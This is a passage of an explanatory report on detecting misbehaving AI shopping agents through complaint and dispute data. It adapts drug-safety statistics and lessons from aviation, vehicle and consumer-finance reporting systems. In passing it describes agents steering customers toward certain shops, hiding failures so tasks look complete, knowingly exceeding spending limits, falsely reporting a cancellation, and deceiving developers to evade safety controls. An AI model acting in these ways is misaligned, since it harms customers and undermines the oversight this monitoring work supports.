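The made-up numbers below illustrate how much the steps can matter together, comparing the $8 protection plan with a duplicate order for a $900 laptop. In this example, agents make each mistake 10,000 times, customers are equally likely to find the right place to complain in both cases, and the same share of complaints succeed.

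| Customers remaining after each step | Unwanted $8 plan | Second $900 laptop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes the mistake | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The customer notices | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| The customer connects it with the agent | 2,500 | 8,000 |
| The customer thinks it worth complaining | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| The customer finds the right place to complain | 500 | 4,000 |
| The company or agency accepts the complaint | 400 | 3,200 |

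The reporting rate is 4% for the unwanted plan and 32% for the duplicate laptop. Agents made both mistakes equally often, but someone counting records would think that duplicate laptops were eight times as common.

Real records would be skewed in the same way. They would contain too many duplicate orders, plainly wrong items, large overspends and purchases that nobody requested, particularly when the agent was well known and had recently been in the news. They would contain too few small add-ons and hardly any cases of slightly worse choices, false reports that customers believed, failed attempts or harm to other people.

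Customers are much better placed to notice a duplicate laptop order than an agent that consistently favors certain shops or hides a failure to make a task look complete. This makes misaligned actions harder to find through complaints, because the duplicate order is often just a slip, while the other two are more likely to reflect what the agent was pursuing. Some misaligned actions are obvious, such as knowingly exceeding a spending limit to complete an order. But if a collection had thousands of complaints about duplicate orders and none about steering users toward certain shops, we could learn almost nothing from it about how often agents steer users.

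## What can be inferred when nobody knows how many problems go unreported?

Complaint counts would be easy to correct if someone knew the reporting rates, but nobody has those rates for real agents. In the invented example of the $8 protection plan and the duplicate laptop, dividing the 400 and 3,200 accepted complaints by their reporting rates of 4% and 32% gives 10,000 mistakes in each case.

Complaints can still be used to compare two agents if customers report the same fraction of problems with each, even if that fraction is only one in twenty. Two statistical methods rely on this assumption. Disproportionality analysis compares the kinds of complaint that different agents receive, and requires only the complaints. A newer test compares an agent's share of complaints with its share of purchases, so it also requires data on how much each agent bought.

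### Comparing kinds of complaint

Drug regulators use disproportionality analysis to check whether one kind of side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. For disputes over agent purchases, the calculation would start from a two-by-two table like this one, which uses invented numbers.

| | Wrong item | Any other complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | a = 60 | b = 340 | 400 |
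| All other agents | c = 300 | d = 3,700 | 4,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of wrong-item disputes for agent X by the share for the other agents:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.15 / 0.075 = 2.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds, meaning the number of wrong-item disputes for each dispute of any other kind:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc = (60 × 3,700) / (340 × 300) ≈ 2.18

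A ratio of 1 would mean that wrong items are as prominent in complaints about X as in complaints about its rivals. To check whether luck could explain a higher ratio, one can calculate a chi-square statistic, here with the usual correction for small tables, where N is the total number of disputes:

χ² = N(|ad − bc| − N/2)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] ≈ 26

Luck alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so it is a very poor explanation for 26.

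Many researchers report a confidence interval instead. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, uses the standard formula:

95% interval = exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

For agent X, this gives an interval of 1.61 to 2.93. The study counts a reaction as disproportionately reported if it has at least three reports and the interval's lower end is above 1. Agent X would easily meet both. But these formulas treat each dispute as a separate piece of evidence. If one faulty update caused all 60 wrong orders in an afternoon, the case against X would be much weaker than it appears from these numbers.

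### A refund that makes an agent look worse

Suppose X's provider starts quietly refunding customers who complain about anything other than a wrong item, so 200 disputes never reach a bank. X now has 60 wrong-item disputes out of 200, or 30%. The PRR doubles to 4.0 and the ROR rises to about 5.3, although the agent makes the same mistakes as before. The ratios would rise by the same amount if the provider had instead fixed the causes of those 200 disputes.

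In a study of drug reports, van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, worked out which missing reports distort the odds ratio. Their result is easier to see in simpler notation than they use. Let r(a), r(b), r(c) and r(d) be the reporting rates for the problems in the four cells of the table. Then:

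reported ROR = true ROR × [r(a) × r(d)] / [r(b) × r(c)]

Several kinds of under-reporting cancel out of this formula:

- If customers report only half of all problems, all four rates halve and the ROR stays the same.
- If X's customers are half as likely as other people to dispute anything, r(a) and r(b) both halve, which also has no effect.
- If customers of every agent are twice as likely to report a wrong item as any other problem, r(a) and r(c) both double and cancel.

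The effect of the quiet refunds doesn't cancel out of the odds ratio, because they lower only r(b). Anything that changes how often people report one kind of problem with one agent can distort the ratio.

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is a little less robust than the reporting odds ratio (ROR). If customers everywhere became twice as likely to report wrong items, X's ROR would still be 2.18, but its PRR would fall from 2.0 to about 1.87.

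Van der Heijden and colleagues give hair loss as a real example of under-reporting that doesn't cancel out when drugs are compared. Chemotherapy often causes hair loss, but doctors and patients rarely report it because they accept it as a side effect of a necessary treatment. Terbinafine, an antifungal drug often taken for unsightly nails, rarely causes hair loss, but people report it relatively often when it does. Similarly, customers of an agent that looks for bargains might accept substitutions that customers of an expensive agent would dispute.

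### What the ratios can't detect

If agent Y caused three times as many problems of every kind as its rivals, the mix of complaints about it would be the same as theirs, so all its ratios would be 1. The worst agent on the market could therefore pass this test, because the ratios describe only people who had a problem and reported it, and don't account for how many people used the agent.

The method also cannot detect a fault that every agent shares. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that it assumes the comparison reports cover a diverse range of products, most of which don't cause the reaction being studied. That is reasonable for a database of thousands of drugs, but there are far fewer shopping agents, and several may run on the same AI model. If they all tend to exceed spending limits, none will stand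 out.

Differences in what customers buy can also make the ratio misleading. In 9,822 Dutch reports, van der Heijden and colleagues found an ROR of 1.58 between diuretics and signs of heart failure. Doctors prescribe diuretics to treat heart failure, so the ratio may mostly reflect the condition patients already had rather than an effect of the drugs. Similarly, Agent X might have many wrong-item disputes because its customers use it to buy spare parts, which are easy to get wrong.

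Comparing only purchases of spare parts would help. The European Medicines Agency reports that in large international databases, analyzing subgroups such as age groups or regions worked better than analyzing all the data together, though small databases may not benefit. Dividing a few thousand agent disputes by product, shop and country would quickly leave too few cases in each group.

Some of the bias disappears when researchers compare two odds ratios. In the Dutch data, the odds ratio between diuretics and heart failure was 1.29 for patients who weren't taking a common type of anti-inflammatory painkiller and 3.04 for those who were. If people tend to report heart failure more often with diuretics, and the painkiller doesn't change that tendency, it affects both figures by the same factor and cancels out when one is divided by the other. The association was therefore about 2.4 times as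 strong with the painkiller, even if both odds ratios are wrong. The same approach could show that agent X has more trouble with wrong items at one marketplace than at others, which would give its developer a good place to start looking.

### Screening many combinations

Comparing 50 agents across 20 kinds of complaint would produce 1,000 ratios, and some would be high by chance. Drug regulators have this problem on a much larger scale. *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues) tested the reporting odds ratio (ROR) on the European database of suspected side effects. With a minimum of three reports per pair, the method flagged 46,309 drug-reaction pairs, of which 4,577 (9.9%) were already known side effects. Some of the rest may have been undiscovered side effects, but most were probably false alarms.

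The method flagged only 12.3% of the 37,154 known side effects in the reference list, mostly because the database contained no reports for about 80% of them. Among the 7,256 with at least one report, it flagged 63%. Changing the formula would not have helped with the side effects that had no reports.

Requiring five reports instead of three removed 15,826 flags and lost only 434 known side effects. This supports the European Medicines Agency's advice to limit false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, since a real but modest risk may never produce a high ratio. A flag is a reason to read the underlying reports, and it can come early. In an evaluation by the agency, statistical screening detected about 54% of the safety issues examined significantly earlier than routine methods did, according to *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues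 Earlier* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2010).

### Comparing complaints with purchases

A count of purchases would remove some of these blind spots, and it is also needed to interpret any change over time. Forter counted a 197-fold increase in agent orders in a year, so disputes could have risen a hundredfold while disputes per order fell by almost half.

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) designed a test that uses such counts to find groups of people whom a system harms unusually often, such as young men given a vaccine or Black applicants for a mortgage. The test compares two shares for each group G. In the notation below, P(G | report) is the probability that a report comes from someone in G.

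- The share of reports is μ = P(G | report).
- The reference share is μ₀ = P(G), the group's share of everyone who used the system.

If a group makes up 20% of users and 35% of reports, reports over-represent it by a factor of 1.75. Either the group has more problems, or its members report more readily. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports for each real problem:

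ρ = P(report) / P(problem), for everyone

ρ(G) = P(report | G) / P(problem | G), for the group

This differs from the reporting rate because it includes reports from people who had no real problem. For agent purchases, it would include customers who merely regretted the purchase.

We want to know the relative risk for group G, RR = P(problem | G) / P(problem), which is the group's rate of problems divided by the average rate for all users.

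1. By Bayes' rule, μ / μ₀ = P(report | G) / P(report). A group is over-represented by exactly as much as its members are likelier to report than the average user.
2. The chance of a report equals the chance of a problem multiplied by the report-to-incidence ratio. Substituting this above and below the line gives μ / μ₀ = RR × ρ(G) / ρ.
3. Suppose that μ / μ₀ is at least β, and that the group over-reports by a factor of at most b, so ρ(G) / ρ ≤ b. Then β ≤ RR × b, and therefore RR ≥ β / b.

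In the example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. This calculation doesn't require knowing what share of problems people report, but it does require choosing b, and the reports can't be used to check that choice. If b could be as high as 2, the same data would guarantee only that the risk is at least 0.875 times the average, which is no evidence of extra harm.

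### Why repeated checks need a different test

A group's share of the reports received so far only estimates its long-run share. If 350 of 1,000 complaints concern one group, its long-run share could easily be 33%, so a statistical test has to allow for luck. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a one in twenty chance of raising a false alarm if it is run only once.

Complaints keep arriving, and anyone monitoring an agent would want to check them often. If nothing is wrong, someone who tests each month's new complaints separately at the 5% level still has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Including earlier complaints in each test makes the tests overlap, so the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly, but with enough checks an ordinary test will eventually raise one.

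A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks. One version that Dai and colleagues tried works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the group's share of reports is higher than βμ₀. After each report, the stake changes as follows:

new stake = old stake × [1 + λ(x − βμ₀)]

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. The size of the bet, λ, is between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts it as reports arrive. For a group with 20% of users and a β of 1.75, βμ₀ is 0.35. With λ at 1, a report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.65, and any other report multiplies it by 0.65. If the group's true share of reports is 35% or less, the stake doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever exceeds 10 is at most 10%.

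Testing many groups at once creates more chances for false alarms, so the threshold rises with the number of groups. For 29 groups and a 10% overall chance of error, the stake has to reach 290. Reaching this higher threshold takes less extra data than it might seem, because a stake that grows at all grows exponentially.

### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first applied their tests to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, took the reference shares from vaccination figures, and processed the 2021 reports in order of arrival. With β set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Two other sequential tests, which count reports instead of betting on them, flagged the young men after 34 and 69 reports.

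The result is encouraging because later medical studies identified the same groups. But the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. Someone monitoring all possible side effects in early 2021 would have needed a reason to pick that one, and the researchers acknowledge that this reason might have come from doctors' case reports.

Their mortgage experiment tested what happens when many reports are mistaken. It used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants whom three large US lenders had turned down. Harm meant rejecting someone with a healthy level of debt relative to income. Nobody had filed reports, so the researchers simulated them in three ways and ran each test on 100 random orderings. They looked for harm among 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The table shows the betting test's results, with averages across the runs.

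| Who reports a rejection | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

(In one of the 100 runs behind the figure of 16,425, the test raised no alarm within 40,000 reports.)

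The flagged groups did suffer more harm, even when most reports came from people whom the lenders had better reason to reject. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result. Some group over-reported by a factor of 2.7 in that case, so with a β of 1.2 the theorem guarantees a relative risk of only 0.44. The test probably did well because the data contained large disparities. A harder trial would use data with no real disparities and very uneven reporting, to see how often the test wrongly flags a group.

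Demanding stronger evidence by raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 required 11 to 26 times as many reports. A large shop might collect 16,000 complaints about agent purchases, but a small provider probably wouldn't before it replaced the agent with a new version.

### From groups of people to versions of an agent

The groups in both experiments are groups of people, but Dai and colleagues note that a group could also be everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine. Likewise, a group could be all purchases made by one version of an agent. If a new version makes 20% of an agent's purchases and receives well over 35% of the complaints, the developer might want to withdraw that version.

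For the test to work, each complaint has to be matched to a version of the agent. Customers seldom know the version, so the provider would have to look it up. In the simple form of the test, complaints also have to arrive more or less independently, which they wouldn't if a viral video prompted 500 people to complain on the same day. Someone also has to justify a value for b, which is hard in the weeks after a release, when people are watching the new version closely.

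Above all, the test needs each version's share of total purchases as a denominator for the complaints. The provider should know this, and a card network could calculate each agent's share if agents' purchases carry a flag. Someone reading public complaints cannot work out either share.

Complaints and purchases have to cover the same transactions, so a partial denominator can be worse than none. Suppose an old and a new version each make 50,000 purchases and cause equally many complaints. The old version usually goes through a commerce protocol, which records 40,000 of its purchases. The new one mostly uses ordinary checkout pages, so the protocol records only 10,000. An analyst using those records would give the new version a reference share of 20%. Because it would receive 50% of the complaints, it would appear over-represented by a factor of 2.5, even though the two versions are equally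 good.

The test can also miss problems in very popular versions. A version that makes 60% of all purchases can be over-represented by a factor of at most 1.67, because it can't receive more than 100% of the complaints. A test with β set to 1.75 would never flag it, however badly it behaved. The test would also find nothing if every version deteriorated at once, perhaps because a popular shop redesigned its checkout, since no version's share of complaints would change.

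### Rates and causes

Neither method can say how often an agent misbehaves. Dai and colleagues do give a formula for the absolute rate of problems in a group, but it requires assumptions about who reports. Let t be how likely affected members of the group are to report, as a multiple of the average reporting rate for all users, and let f be the same multiple for unaffected members. If t is larger than f, then:

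rate of problems ≥ (β − f) / (t − f)

In their example, β is 1.5, f is 1 and t is 2, so at least half the group has had a problem. But people who have had a problem could easily be 51 times as likely to report as the average user, since most users have nothing to report. With t at 51, the same data imply a rate of at least 1%. The complaints don't show which value of t is right, so choosing between 1% and 50% requires other evidence, such as a check of randomly chosen purchases, including ones that nobody complained about.

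The methods don't establish causes either. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a methodological review, warns that the ratios can't estimate risks and don't necessarily show that a drug caused a reaction. In their later paper on reporting systems for AI, Dai and colleagues describe a similar limit of Reddit posts. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but without usage data they can't show how common such use was or whether the new model caused the growth.

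A new version of a shopping agent might receive more complaints because its provider gave it first to paying subscribers, who buy more flights. The sequential test could then correctly find a higher risk even if the new version didn't cause it. The provider could rule out this explanation by assigning customers to versions at random without telling them which one they have. The two groups would then buy similar things and be equally likely to report a problem, which would also justify setting b close to 1. Any lasting difference in complaints would be due to the version, but the provider would still have to read the agent logs to tell whether the extra problems were slips or misaligned actions.

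## What have drug, aviation, vehicle and finance regulators learned from such reports?

Several US agencies have spent decades collecting reports without knowing how many problems go unreported. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps FAERS, a database of suspected drug side effects, and runs a similar one for vaccines, VAERS, with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) takes complaints about cars, and the CFPB takes complaints about financial companies.

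| System | Who reports | What a report contains | Who reviews it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAERS and VAERS | Patients, doctors, manufacturers | Product, suspected reaction, patient's age and sex | FDA, and the CDC for vaccines | A study, a warning or a withdrawal |
| ASRS | Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew | The reporter's account, coded by analysts | Aviation professionals working for NASA | An alert to whoever can fix the hazard |
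| NHTSA complaints | Mostly vehicle owners | Vehicle number, faulty part, account, any crash or injury | NHTSA's defect investigators | An investigation and perhaps a recall |
| CFPB complaints | Customers | Company, product, type of problem, account | The company, and CFPB staff | Money, a correction or an explanation |

### A real side effect and a false alarm

RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, went on sale in the US in 1998. By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. With about 1.5 million doses given, that many cases could have occurred even without the vaccine, but VAERS misses many cases, and most of the reported ones had begun within a week of a dose. The CDC advised doctors to stop using RotaShield while it investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Studies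 comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants estimated roughly one extra case per 5,000 to 10,000 vaccinated infants.

Reports about dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in 2010, turned out to be misleading. FAERS, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, received many more reports of serious and fatal bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, the drug it was meant to replace. The FDA then compared new users of both drugs in insurers' and hospitals' records, and found that bleeding in the brain and gut was 1.8 to 2.6 times as common with warfarin. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and seldom reported it, whereas dabigatran was new. But a later FDA study of more than 134,000 older patients found that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain than warfarin and more in the gut.

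Anyone comparing reports alone would have worried much more about dabigatran than about RotaShield.

### Why the FDA built Sentinel

The records that cleared dabigatran came from a pilot version of Sentinel, a system that Congress ordered in 2007. In 2004, the painkiller Vioxx had left the market after a clinical trial linked it to heart attacks. Voluntary reports are poor at revealing this kind of harm. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect a painkiller.

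In the FDA's Sentinel system, insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the agency's queries on them and send back summaries. The records don't depend on anyone suspecting that a drug caused harm. They include everyone who took the drug, so the FDA can calculate how often patients were harmed. The agency still needs to know what to look for, and a voluntary report often prompts the query.

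A similar system for agent purchases could ask card networks, shops and agent providers to run the same query on their own records. The query might count the orders each version of an agent placed and how many of them customers returned within 30 days. It could also compare prices, which would reveal slightly worse choices like the $46 sheets.

### Immunity for pilots

ASRS asks people to report their own mistakes. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude may have broken a rule of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a report can prevent both penalties if the pilot sends it within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it. The violation must also have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Crimes and accidents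 don't qualify.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, removes identifying details from the account and destroys the original. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA doesn't let analysts hold jobs with the FAA or airlines.

NASA can alert whoever is able to fix a hazard, but it can't order them to act. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather. After another, an FAA office found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern. A single report can be enough for a correction like this because someone can check the chart. By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280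 reports.

Customers who complain about an agent usually have no violation of their own to admit. The closest equivalent to the pilot is the agent's provider, whose staff can find mistakes that customers missed by checking the agent's logs. A regulator could encourage providers to check by waiving penalties for misbehavior that they promptly report, as long as they still compensate customers. The waiver would have to exclude deliberate conduct, or a provider could steer customers towards shops that pay it and then report the steering as an accident.

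### Why ASRS can't show how often things go wrong

The FAA advises that reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System can be very effective for identifying hazards but generally shouldn't be used to determine trends. Some people don't know the system exists, and others report mainly to protect themselves. Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* repeats NASA's similar caveat that a set of 50 drone reports can't show how common a problem is.

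The public database is a further selection, with fewer than 20% of the reports, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Analysts choose which reports merit full analysis and merge those about the same event, so a rise in one category might reflect what interested the analysts that year. NASA also warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports.

Between 2001 and 2004, NASA tried to measure how often incidents occurred by asking more than 29,000 pilots how many hours they had flown and how many incidents they had seen. The National Research Council concluded that nobody should use the answers to measure rates or trends (Wood, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, 2009). It found that the sample included too many pilots of wide-body aircraft and too few of small ones. Many of the reported incident counts and flying hours were also implausibly high. Surveying a random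 sample of agents' customers would be a sensible way to estimate the reporting rate, but the survey could fail in the same way if it asked them to recall every purchase from the past year.

### Phantom braking and the ignition switch

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months that they braked suddenly at highway speed while driver assistance was on. Fewer than one complaint per thousand cars was enough, partly because the complaints described the same unusual behavior. They also concerned only recent models, which Tesla had started building without radar in May 2021. The Washington Post had reported on the braking two weeks earlier, when it had counted fewer than half as many complaints, so publicity probably prompted many of the 354.

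The agency had missed a much deadlier defect in General Motors cars. The ignition switch in some models could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. Over 11 years, NHTSA received more than 260 complaints about GM cars that turned off while being driven. That averages two a month, compared with about 39 a month for the Teslas.

NHTSA came close to finding the defect in 2007. An official proposed investigating why airbags hadn't inflated in two of the models, citing 29 complaints and four fatal crashes. A review panel turned down the proposal because it decided that the models didn't stand out from similar cars. That year a Wisconsin state trooper who examined a fatal crash concluded that the ignition switch might have disabled the airbags, and his report reached NHTSA's files. GM, which knew far more about the switch than the agency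 did, didn't begin its recall until 2014. The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

Drivers whose engines cut out and families whose airbags failed reported different problems, so complaints about the same defect were divided between categories. Disputes over AI agents could be divided in the same way. Suppose a shopping agent loses track of its earlier steps whenever a web page reloads. One customer gets two laptops, another gets an unwanted protection plan and a third gets the wrong size. Judging by the reason codes, these would look like three unrelated problems, and the agent's figures for each might look ordinary next to other agents' figures. Investigators could find the common cause in the agent's logs, but only if they compared logs across categories.

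### What the CFPB records

The CFPB's database is the closest of these systems to card disputes. Its published rows, copied on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, include the date, product, problem type, company, state, ZIP code and company response. They have no separate field for whether an AI agent was involved.

The CFPB received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 352,400 in 2019, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Credit reporting accounted for 88% of them. Complaints about purchases by AI agents would more likely be among the 114,101 about credit cards or the 104,227 about checking and savings accounts.

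The CFPB sends most complaints to the company, which has 15 days to respond, or 60 if it needs more time. The company categorizes its own response. For credit card complaints, companies reported paying money in 12% of cases, giving other relief in 19% and giving only an explanation in 63%.

These categories would make poor labels. When the category a company chose didn't match its letter to the customer, the company had most often chosen "closed with explanation" even though the customer had received money or other relief. The CFPB also learned that companies defined non-monetary relief differently, and it issued a new manual in 2026 to standardize the definition. Later changes in the figures could reflect the manual rather than how companies treat customers.

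The CFPB attributes the growth in complaints partly to language models and AI agents, which it says let people flood the system with duplicate and false submissions. It also blames credit repair companies and social media influencers. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 on suspicion of fraud, but a single credit reporting company made more than 90% of those returns, so the total may reflect that company's policy more than the number of fraudulent complaints.

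### The end of published narratives

In August 2026, the CFPB stopped publishing customers' own descriptions of their complaints, known as narratives. It argued that the narratives are unverified and one-sided, mislead consumers, and needlessly harm companies' reputations. The lenders' trade group AFSA welcomed the decision, writing in *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026) that "a complaint is a claim, not a finding." Consumer advocates quoted in NCLC's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* replied that hiding the details lets problems grow.

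AFSA is right that a complaint isn't a finding, but without the narratives, outsiders can no longer search new complaints for agents' mistakes. The CFPB still collects narratives and shares complaint information with other agencies. Its online reading room holds the narratives it had already published, but most of those predate the recent growth in purchases by agents.

The agency has also made complaining slower. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026) reported in February that users had to click through three extra pages before they could file a complaint. The pages concern credit reports, but they may also discourage someone with a complaint about an AI agent.

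### Have CFPB complaints led to enforcement?

Dai and colleagues cite the CFPB as a system that resolves individual complaints without acting on patterns. To their knowledge, insights from its complaint database have not led to further enforcement or legislation. They blame the system's design rather than the complaints, citing academics who found worrying trends in the data.

Audits suggest that the CFPB uses complaints to help decide what to examine and investigate. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Bureau Efforts to Share Consumer Complaint Data Internally Are Generally Effective* (2019), from the inspector general who oversees the CFPB, describes software that detected statistically significant changes in complaint volume and a "Spike Committee" that managed the agency's response. Of the 17 staff members the auditors interviewed in the supervision and enforcement division, seven said that complaints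 helped decide which companies to examine and when. Some said that complaints helped identify possible violations or supported leads from examinations. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The CFPB Can Enhance Certain Aspects of Its Enforcement Investigations Process* (2024) lists complaints among the sources that enforcement staff use to find violations that may warrant an investigation.

The CFPB therefore looked for patterns, and complaints fed into its enforcement. But this evidence doesn't show that any particular case began because of a pattern in the complaints, rather than a few striking ones or an examination. The interviewees were also describing their own work, and the auditors hadn't chosen them at random. According to American Banker's *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports*, the CFPB deleted 35 supervisory reports from its website, along with older press releases.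 These may have contained better evidence.

Dai and colleagues may be closer to the truth about the CFPB of 2026. In its *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026), Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy coalition that opposes the agency's current leadership, counted 47 dismissed or terminated enforcement cases and only one new case. Complaints have little effect on companies if the agency that collects them rarely brings cases.

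### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a specific AI system report their experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to evaluate how the system behaves, and certain findings lead to action. VAERS fits this design for vaccines because its staff monitor it for unusually frequent reactions and investigate them. The AI Incident Database doesn't fit because it collects separate news events about many systems. Dai and colleagues know of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

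Two examples show why they insist on combining reports: in each, a company could have dismissed one person's story as an exception. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos and that people who didn't speak English were the worst affected. The FairFare project collected pay data from rideshare drivers. Drivers used the results to organize, and the results also influenced legislation.

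Choosing an administrator involves a compromise. A shopping agent's provider knows when it released each version and can withdraw a bad one, but it can ignore unwelcome findings. An outside agency or charity can apply public or legal pressure, but it has little information beyond the reports. A middle option is an organization that uses the agent, such as a company whose employees order supplies through it. It could compare orders with its own purchasing records and threaten to switch providers.

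Deciding in advance how to act on findings would make them harder to ignore. A provider might commit to suspending any version of its agent whose share of complaints exceeds its share of purchases by an agreed factor. Dai and colleagues don't require a numerical rule like this, but without some commitment, people can keep arguing about the data for as long as the agent is profitable.

### A public-health approach

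Epidemiologists also have to make decisions before they have complete counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, suggest judging roughly what stage a type of AI incident has reached instead of waiting for an exact rate. They define six stages:

1. Nobody has observed an incident.
2. Incidents are rare.
3. Incidents are growing faster than use of the system, without effective controls.
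4. Incidents are persistently common, and controls haven't reduced them.
5. Incidents still occur regularly, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Controls have made incidents rare.

To assign a type of incident to a stage, Abraham and colleagues adjust its count for reporting delays, the amount of use and media attention. They tried this on driverless cars, for which California provides unusually good data. Companies testing the cars there must report collisions, and the state records how many miles they drive. They compared those figures with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database and concluded that statistical models couldn't reliably determine the stage by themselves and that experts should decide after seeing the models' results.

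This approach would suit agent purchases better than many AI incidents, because payment companies could count purchases the way California counts miles. For deepfakes, the researchers had to estimate use from the popularity of software on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

### Agents that change every week

Most of these systems monitor products that stay the same for years. Investigators can keep collecting reports about a vaccine because next year's doses will be nearly identical. But a shopping agent may get a new model, new instructions or a new way of filling in forms every week. In the driverless car data, the average reporting delay was 170 days, and a card dispute can arrive up to 120 days after a purchase. By then, the provider may have replaced the agent many times.

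For a new version, screening individual reports quickly, as ASRS does, therefore seems more useful than waiting for a statistical pattern. If a customer says that the agent paid after being told only to look, the provider can repeat the task the same day. The provider would learn of such cases sooner through a report button inside the agent than through a bank. Disputes would be more useful for finding problems that persist across versions, such as a tendency to exceed spending limits.

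NHTSA's form asks for the vehicle identification number, which identifies the owner's exact car, though it doesn't show which software the car had on the day it braked. An agent could automatically attach a similar identifier to each order, showing which version of the agent placed it. Copying NASA's practice of destroying original reports would be a mistake if it also destroyed the link between the order and that version.

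Frequent changes help in one respect, because a provider can often restore last week's agent in minutes, whereas withdrawing a vaccine can leave children unprotected and recalling 2.6 million cars takes years. A false alarm therefore does less harm, and a provider could reasonably act on weaker evidence than the FDA would need. It should still keep a copy of the suspect version to test. Otherwise the complaints may stop without anyone learning whether the agent had made a mistake or taken a misaligned action.

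### Reporting duties in the EU and California

New laws require some AI companies to report incidents, but an ordinary wrong purchase falls outside the main ones.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, though its rules for those systems don't apply yet. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring but not general shopping. A separate reporting duty covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which may run a shopping agent. But a serious incident means a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The purchase of Fowler's eggs or a duplicate laptop wouldn't qualify. It's less clear whether Muse's disclosure of Robb's address would, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

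California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The public can report them too. These incidents involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks, and financial damage counts as catastrophic only if a single incident causes more than $1 billion of it. A million duplicate orders for $900 laptops would fall below that threshold. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that falsely tells a customer it has cancelled a subscription would not meet that test.

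California requires a report when a driverless test car has a collision, but SB 53 does not require one when a shopping agent spends a customer's money on the wrong flight.

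## Can a dispute be matched to what the agent was told and what it did?

To find out why an agent bought the wrong thing, an investigator has to know what the customer asked for and what the agent did. The agent's provider usually has records of both, while everyone else involved has different parts of the evidence. But the provider takes no part in a card dispute, so its records don't reach the bank.

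| Who | What they have | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's provider | The conversation and the agent log | Any notice that the customer disputed the charge |
| Merchant | The order, the price and the delivery record | The customer's instructions |
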